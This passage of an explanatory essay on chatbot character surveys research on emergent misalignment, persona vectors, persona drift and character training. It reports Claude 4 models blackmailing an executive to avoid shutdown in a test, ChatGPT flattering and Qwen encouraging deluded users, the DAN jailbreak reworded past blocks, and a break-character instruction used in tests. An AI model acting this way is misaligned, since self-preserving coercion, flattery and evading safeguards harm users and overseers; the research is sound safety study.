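Real training is messier than this example, and Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to treat training as only updating on evidence. But the example shows how a developer could see no effect from a little bad data and then a large effect from slightly more.

The theory also suggests a remedy. If the user asks for insecure code, perhaps to show students what to avoid, writing it no longer implies malice. Researchers call training on such requests inoculation prompting, and models trained this way do not become broadly misaligned on the usual tests. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

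Another prediction is that the characters exist before post-training begins. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, tested this on copies of OLMo 3 saved during pre-training. They could compute working persona vectors after 0.22 percent of pre-training, and the early vectors still changed the finished assistant's behaviour. Evil reached full strength early, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pre-training.

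The theory explains the goblins less well. The Nerdy prompt asked for playful language, so a playful answer should have implied little about the assistant's character once the prompt was gone. One could reply that the prompt didn't ask for goblins, so they still counted as evidence of an assistant who likes them. That is plausible, but it shows how easily the theory can explain a result after the fact, and predicting one is harder. Versions of the theory had existed since 2022, yet the insecure-code result still surprised the field, and Marks and colleagues published their account a year after it.

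They are also unsure how complete the theory is. They suggest that if a developer trained a model to maximize engagement, it might learn to try one character after another until it found one that kept the user talking. None of the characters would need to care about engagement, so understanding their personalities would not be enough to predict the model's behavior.

### When the push comes from a prompt

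Researchers retrained the model in most of these experiments, but xAI attributed Grok's July 2025 posts to a system prompt. The results therefore apply to Grok only if a prompt can have effects similar to those of retraining.

Marks and colleagues note that the persona vectors found by Chen and colleagues change in response to system prompts, examples in a conversation and training data. This suggests that a prompt and a training run can strengthen the same character, though a prompt does so only while it is in use.

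Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect directly in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. They showed models eight pieces of harmful advice about risky investments or extreme sports, then asked unrelated questions. They presented the same advice either as an assistant's earlier answers, followed by a space for the next answer, or as documents to consult.

When the advice looked like an assistant's own answers, the share of misaligned answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was 30 percentage points higher for investments and 31.6 points higher for sports. The share stayed below 1 percent when the advice appeared in documents. Harmful text therefore caused misalignment only when the model treated it as something to continue.

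An explicit instruction could have the same effect. When the researchers asked the model to continue in the style of the investment documents, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 68 percent. Similarly, xAI's older instructions told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The experiment makes it more plausible that this line, combined with a hateful thread, could change much more about Grok's replies than their tone.

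The effect varied widely between models, though. Grok 4.1 showed it for investment advice, but at 10.9 points it was about a third as large as Gemini's. Several other models showed no difference between the two presentations. Their developers had somehow produced assistants that were unaffected by the pressure, so it is hard to argue that every model would have been affected as Grok was.

Liu and colleagues also tried a system message that marked the harmful text as untrusted evidence. With this message in place, human reviewers found no misaligned answers among the outputs they sampled. On 12 July, xAI added a similar instruction for Grok never to parrot the context, so this fix was probably sensible.

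Grok 4.1 came out months after the Hitler posts, and reckless advice is different from racist jokes, so this is only indirect evidence about July 2025. Timoneda provides some evidence from ordinary political conversation. When scripted users revealed their views on abortion, Grok's answers about guns also shifted to match, which didn't happen with any other system in the study. Americans' views on abortion predict their views on guns fairly well, so Grok may have been responding to the kind of person it seemed to be talking to. Nobody outside xAI can tell whether the company intended this, and Timoneda notes that researchers can no longer query Grok 3 to study how the behaviour developed.

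### What a developer could measure first

Defenders of the steering explanation have a good reply to most of this evidence. If a developer can measure how a trait will spread before releasing a model, the spread is predictable, and a company that doesn't measure it has chosen not to find out.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, give this reply its best support. They trained five small open models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject, varying the amount of data and other settings, and measured how often the behaviour appeared on other subjects. For each pair of subjects, nearly all the models fell close to a single line:

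Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, stretches out percentages near 0 and 100 so that the relationship becomes a straight line. α sets the height of the line, and β sets how strongly the trait spreads. For example, if α is −0.8 and β is 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers 10 percent of the time on the trained subject will give them about 6 percent of the time on the new one. The rate on the new subject rises to about 21 percent when the rate on the trained subject is 50 percent, and to about 49 percent when it is 90 percent.

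The researchers tested whether the line could predict new results by leaving out one model at a time, fitting the line to the others and using it to predict the missing one. The predictions typically accounted for 94 percent of the variation in how far the behaviour spread for sycophancy, and 67 percent for unsafe advice. OLMo 3 was an exception for one pair of subjects. Its line was much flatter than the others', so a developer relying on the usual line could have been badly wrong about it.

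Mukherjee and colleagues found that a model trained to flatter people who asked legal questions flattered people roughly as often when they asked about finance or sport. A developer who rewards flattery on one subject should therefore expect it on other subjects too, which makes any surprise at the flattery that followed OpenAI's reward change in April 2025 harder to excuse. The results were published more than a year after that change, but OpenAI could have run a simple test on several subjects at the time.

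A developer who can predict the spread can't always prevent it. When changing the learning rate or the length of training reduced the spread, it was mostly because the model had learned less of the trait. Retraining only the model's last few layers reduced the spread for unsafe advice, but not for sycophancy.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that a model's activations before harmful training help predict which prompts will bring out misalignment afterwards. The predictions were considerably less accurate when the researchers only paraphrased a prompt or added a random token to the end. These changes keep the prompt's meaning but could still affect how the model behaved.

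Dubiński and colleagues show that a test can miss misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. But when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned.

The same pattern appeared with insecure code. A version of GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time in ordinary use, but 22.3 percent of the time when a system prompt told it to format its answer like code. Developers normally mix any bad data with a lot of good data, so this mixture is closer to real training than a dataset in which every answer is bad.

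Dubiński and colleagues also found that remedies for misalignment can leave some of it in place. Wang and colleagues had removed nearly all the misalignment from a badly trained model with about 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 examples of good conversation, and their model passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt looked like code. After inoculation prompting, harmless prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt could also bring the behaviour back.

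*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on quick repairs for another reason. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but the cure depended largely on differences in answer length. When the answers were of similar length, the model could go back and forth between good and bad behaviour. The paper concludes that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied. That may be reassuring about how common it is, but an effect that depends on answer length is hard for developers to predict.

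Researchers have made some progress in predicting hidden triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts were most likely to revive a suppressed behaviour when their activations most resembled the inoculation prompt's. Comparing activations predicted this better than comparing wording. A developer could use this to choose test prompts, provided it already knew what behaviour it had suppressed.

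Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. They knew which misbehaviour they were looking for, had questions that reliably produced it, and compared the model before and after brief training. A developer checking a new chatbot has many more changes to examine and may not know what to look for.

The reply therefore works better for some traits than for others. By 2025 every large developer knew that chatbots could flatter people or repeat racist abuse, and tests for both cost little compared with training a model. A company that released a chatbot without running them had made a choice, even if it could not have predicted exactly how bad the behaviour would be. But nobody had a test for mentions of goblins, and OpenAI counted them in November 2025 only because a safety researcher had come across a few and asked colleagues to add the word to their list.

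## How firmly a trained character holds

In most experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers retrained the model. A chatbot's users can only send it messages, so its persona is fragile in the everyday sense if an ordinary conversation or a fairly simple trick is enough to displace it.

By that standard, early ChatGPT was very fragile. In December 2022, users found that it would drop its rules if they told it to play DAN, a character whose name stood for "do anything now". OpenAI blocked the trick, users reworded it, and DAN went through at least 13 versions over the following year. Understanding AI reports that developers have since mostly stopped such tricks from working for casual users, by training models on large collections of them and giving the models fuller characters, though experts can still get past these defenses.

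### Training a character on purpose

Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes how the company first gave a model a fuller character. Staff wrote a list of traits in the first person, including a commitment not to tell people only what they want to hear. Claude then wrote messages that would bring out each trait, gave several answers to each, and ranked its answers by how well they fitted the traits. Anthropic used the rankings to train a preference model, which does the same job as the reward model in RLHF.

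Researchers checked by hand how each trait changed the model, but the process did not use users' approval. More than ten months before OpenAI released HH, Anthropic wrote that "an excessive desire to be engaging" would be a bad trait in a model. Anthropic wanted the traits to work as nudges rather than rules, and it published no measurements of how firmly they held.

Maiya and colleagues made that measurable by publishing their own version of the method. They applied it to three small open models and 11 personas, ranging from poetic to malicious. For each persona they wrote a constitution, a list of about ten statements such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model, given the constitution, answered a set of prompts in character, while the model in training answered the same prompts without it. Training then made the model more likely to give the in-character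 answers and less likely to give its original ones.

After that, the half-finished model wrote 10,000 pieces about itself, such as an encyclopedia-style biography, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then trained it on this material. This step fills in details that nobody had specified. For example, a Llama model with a nonchalant persona wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

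The researchers tested whether the personas would hold by adding an instruction to break character to each of 500 prompts, using eight different wordings. One told the model to ignore any role-play and answer in a way that was true to its "real identity". A separate program then predicted which of the 11 personas had written each answer, and the researchers counted a persona as having held if the prediction was correct.

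Personas that came only from a system prompt often reverted to the usual helpful assistant. Activation steering, which adds a persona vector while the model writes, held up much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The trained personas held best on average, and their answers made more sense than those from steering. When steered towards sarcasm, for example, Llama answered a question about vaccines with a long rant in capital letters.

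Another test is closer to Bing's failure, where one lapse led to more. The original model, with no special persona, gave the first answer in a conversation. The user then said "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue. A score of 1 means the program identified every persona correctly. The Llama, Qwen and Gemma models trained only on the in-character answers scored 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84. After the extra training on their own writing, they scored 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95.

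This is good evidence that a developer can make a character firmer by working on it. But the models were small, the conversation had only two turns, and the program was trained to recognize personas on the same kinds of answers it later classified. It also mostly detected manner, so it could miss a model that stayed sarcastic throughout but agreed to something it should refuse.

The scores are averages over all 11 personas, including a flatterer and a saboteur, so the method can make a bad character firm too.

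Maiya and colleagues also measured the models' preferences before this training by repeatedly offering each one a choice between two traits from a list of about 150. When they asked Google's Gemma 3 4B which trait it would most like to adopt, "anxious" ranked highest. Google has no obvious commercial or political reason to want an anxious assistant, so it seems that nobody chose this trait. The three models also started with fairly different preferences. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.44, but it rose to 0.87 after the researchers trained them all to have the same loving persona.

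### Which conversations move a model

To measure how far a model strays from its default character, Lu and colleagues studied three larger open models from Google, Alibaba and Meta, as released. They had the models play 275 characters, collected up to 1,200 answers for each, and averaged the activations for every character. They then found the direction along which the characters differed most. In all three models, it ran from consultants and reviewers at one end to bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other, and the default assistant was very close to the consultants.

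They defined the Assistant Axis with the same kind of subtraction that produces a persona vector:

Assistant Axis = average activation as the default assistant − average activation across the other characters

Another AI model then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. The models stayed near their default character when they helped with code or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation, Alibaba's Qwen encouraged a simulated user who believed he was awakening an AI mind. When he mentioned that his family was worried, Qwen told him, "You're touching the edges of something real."

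The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in a model's position on the axis. Lu and colleagues conclude that this message matters more than the model's previous position. If they are right, long conversations are risky mainly because of what users end up saying, and less because the character weakens over time. These two causes are hard to separate, though, because what a user writes next depends on what the model has just said.

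A model that has drifted from its trained character can also return to it. In one conversation, the researchers told Qwen to play a broker who arranged insider trading, and it gave unethical advice for several turns. After some ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to the normal range, and it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs. "Fragile" is a slightly misleading word for this because it suggests lasting damage.

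A model can stray from its default character without becoming harmful. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Across all the characters, distance from the assistant correlated only moderately with harm, between 0.39 and 0.52. But models very rarely gave harmful answers when they were close to the assistant, so a model that drifts away loses some protection.

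### Holding the model in place

Lu and colleagues then tried to limit the drift. Their method, activation capping, checks how far the activations lie along the axis and pushes them back if they fall below a set minimum:

new activations = old activations − v × min(score − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to a length of 1, the score is the activations' position along it, and τ (tau) is the minimum score. If τ is 5 and the score is 3, the smaller of −2 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds two units of the axis and raises the score to 5. If the score is 6, the formula changes nothing. The researchers set τ close to the average score of the model's default answers.

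The researchers tested capping on Qwen and Llama with prompts that told the model to play someone who would help with a harmful request. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60 percent, and the models did about as well as before on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions and emotional intelligence. When they replayed the conversation about awakening an AI with capping on, Qwen no longer encouraged the delusion.

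Without capping, the prompts drew harmful answers between 65 and 89 percent of the time, depending on the model, so a 60 percent cut would still leave a rate of roughly 26 to 35 percent. The researchers chose the settings that did best on these tests, so the method might do a little worse on new ones. They regard its use in a commercial product as an unsolved problem.

None of the three was a leading commercial model, and the users were simulated. Lu and colleagues did not test the models that Maiya's team had trained, and Maiya's team did not test them in 15-turn conversations with someone in distress. The two studies therefore don't show whether character training would have prevented this drift.

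### ChatGPT in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), writing that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. It said ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later.

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Canada, talked with GPT-4o for weeks. The conversation began in May 2025 with a question about pi and ended with him warning computer scientists that his new mathematics, which was worthless, could break encryption. Understanding AI suggests persona drift as a cause but says it's difficult to be sure. Drift may explain less of this case than it seems to, because ChatGPT was flattering Brooks early on. When he said that science seemed to take "a 2D approach to a 4D world", ChatGPT called the remark incredibly insightful.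 OpenAI had by then restored GG, which its chief executive had complained about, so much of the flattery may have been part of the default character.

OpenAI's later figures suggest that the safeguards improve when the company works on them. Two months after its admission, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut the number of answers that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 percent. Long conversations seem to have been harder to fix. Nina Vasan, whose Stanford lab compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o that October, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 still couldn't detect harmful patterns over many exchanges. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had made meaningful improvements.

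OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50 percent where the risk was suicide or self-harm, and by 16 percent where it was harm to others. It doesn't give the starting rates, so we can't tell how often ChatGPT still fails. A 50 percent improvement could mean going from 30 safe responses in a hundred to 45, or from 60 to 90. OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself, and they measured whether ChatGPT noticed danger building up, which is only one part of staying in character.

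### Was there a character to begin with?

If *the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025) is right, a chatbot's character may be loose because developers never specified much of it. When developers first asked a base model to play a helpful AI assistant, no such assistant existed, so the model had no text by one to learn from. ChatGPT's first system prompt began "Assistant is a large language model trained by OpenAI", which gave the model very little information about the character it was meant to play.

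According to this argument, the model fills the gap with whatever people have written about AI. That was largely science fiction at first, but later it included articles and posts about real chatbots, so each generation of models learns what an assistant is like partly from public opinion of the previous one. The persistence of Sydney's style in later models fits this well. The argument might also explain why models drift when users ask about the models' inner lives, since developers probably provide fewer examples on that subject than on routine tasks such as spreadsheets.

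Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed with basically everything in *the void* except the claim that discussing possible future alignment problems substantially affects models. The *Alignment Pretraining* experiment gives him some support, because post-training removed most of the differences that text about AI had caused earlier in training. Another respondent praised the central idea of *the void* but thought that Constitutional AI, the method behind Anthropic's character training, deserved more weight. If a developer can write down a character and train a model to adopt it, the model's character need not stay undefined.

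Kind (2025), in *Humans Are Voids Too*, objects that people also play characters. They improvise and talk differently to different groups, so speaking "as yourself" is partly choosing a role. This is true, but a person who changes roles keeps the same body and needs, and usually the same memories, while a chatbot has much less to hold it steady when the conversation changes.

Lu and colleagues have evidence that much of the assistant character came from human roles the models had learned before assistant training, and not only from text about AI. They took two base models, which had never been trained as assistants, pushed their activations towards the assistant end of the axis, and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The models increasingly described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals.

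### A gap in Claude's training

The best evidence for nostalgebraist's argument comes from a 2025 test in which Anthropic gave Claude 4 models access to a fictional firm's email. The emails revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. In some runs, the model tried to blackmail him. Other companies' models behaved similarly.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace this mainly to a gap in the training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good behaviour consisted of chats with a user, but the test had the model use tools and act alone. They think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the trained character gave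 some protection.

Maiya is sceptical of such tests. He told Understanding AI that if researchers set up a story that builds towards an AI doing something bad, it is "not very surprising" when the AI does it. When asked, Claude Opus said in 65 percent of cases that it thought it was being tested. This is a good reason not to treat the blackmail rate as a forecast of behaviour in real offices. But a firm character should hold even in such a story, and Claude Opus's often didn't.

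Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those it was tested on, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. The rate fell to about 3 percent when the AI in the examples also reasoned carefully about its values, and using more of these examples brought it to about 1 percent.

In another set of examples, the user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude only gave advice. This set looked much less like the test but did as well with about one twenty-eighth of the data. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate was 19 percent.

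The team also tried to change the model's expectations about AI in general. They trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and on invented stories about AI characters who behaved well. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and some showed the AI setting boundaries or coping with self-criticism. None was specifically about blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. In another experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. This fits nostalgebraist's argument well, since stories about AI changed the model's behavior.

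Kutasov and colleagues report on their own company's models, and they acknowledge that their tests can't rule out failures elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Opus 4.5 had a blackmail rate of zero, but it gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what it believed itself. The researchers take this as a sign that the model is "still not fully attaching to the Claude persona".

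Anthropic had trained Claude's character, but mostly in chat, and then released a model that could also act alone with tools. A careful engineer might have guessed that the new setting needed its own training, but even after seeing the failures, the company did not at first know what caused them.

### Comparing the developers

If work on a character makes it firmer, developers who do more of it should have fewer incidents. None of the three best-known failures involved Claude, and Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022, years before OpenAI used one to decide on a launch. This gives some support to the view that fragility depends partly on effort. If so, a company that launches without doing the work has chosen a fragile persona, and its incidents reflect both fragile training and a deliberate decision by the developer.

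But a count of famous incidents is a poor way to compare chatbots. Suppose two chatbots each go badly wrong for one user in a million every week. One with 800 million weekly users, as ChatGPT had in late 2025, will produce 800 cases a week, while one with 20 million will produce 20. Reporters are much more likely to find a case from the larger chatbot, even though both fail at the same rate.

Chatbots have different users, too. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that a model will look firm if its users mostly want help with code, but the same model could drift badly if lonely people talked to it every night. Products also expose models to different text. Bing could read news stories about itself, and Grok had to reply publicly under hateful posts. And companies that look for failures and publish them will seem to have more. The public knows about Claude's blackmail because Anthropic tested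 for it and published the result.

Tests that give every model the same input avoid many of these problems. Models have differed widely in such tests, for instance in how often they wrongly went along with a user. But the tests can't show how much of the difference comes from character training, because companies seldom reveal how much of that training they do.

Similar training does not always produce the same character, either. *Character Training Induces Motivation Clarification* discusses why Claude 3 Opus, which some observers consider unusually committed to good behaviour, turned out so different from models with very similar training. The paper points to the character training that Anthropic introduced with Claude 3. That may explain why Opus differs from Claude 2, but Claude 3 Sonnet presumably had the same character training, and Opus's admirers don't describe Sonnet in the same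 way. These are impressions rather than measurements, but if they are right, Anthropic gave Opus a better character than it knew how to produce deliberately.
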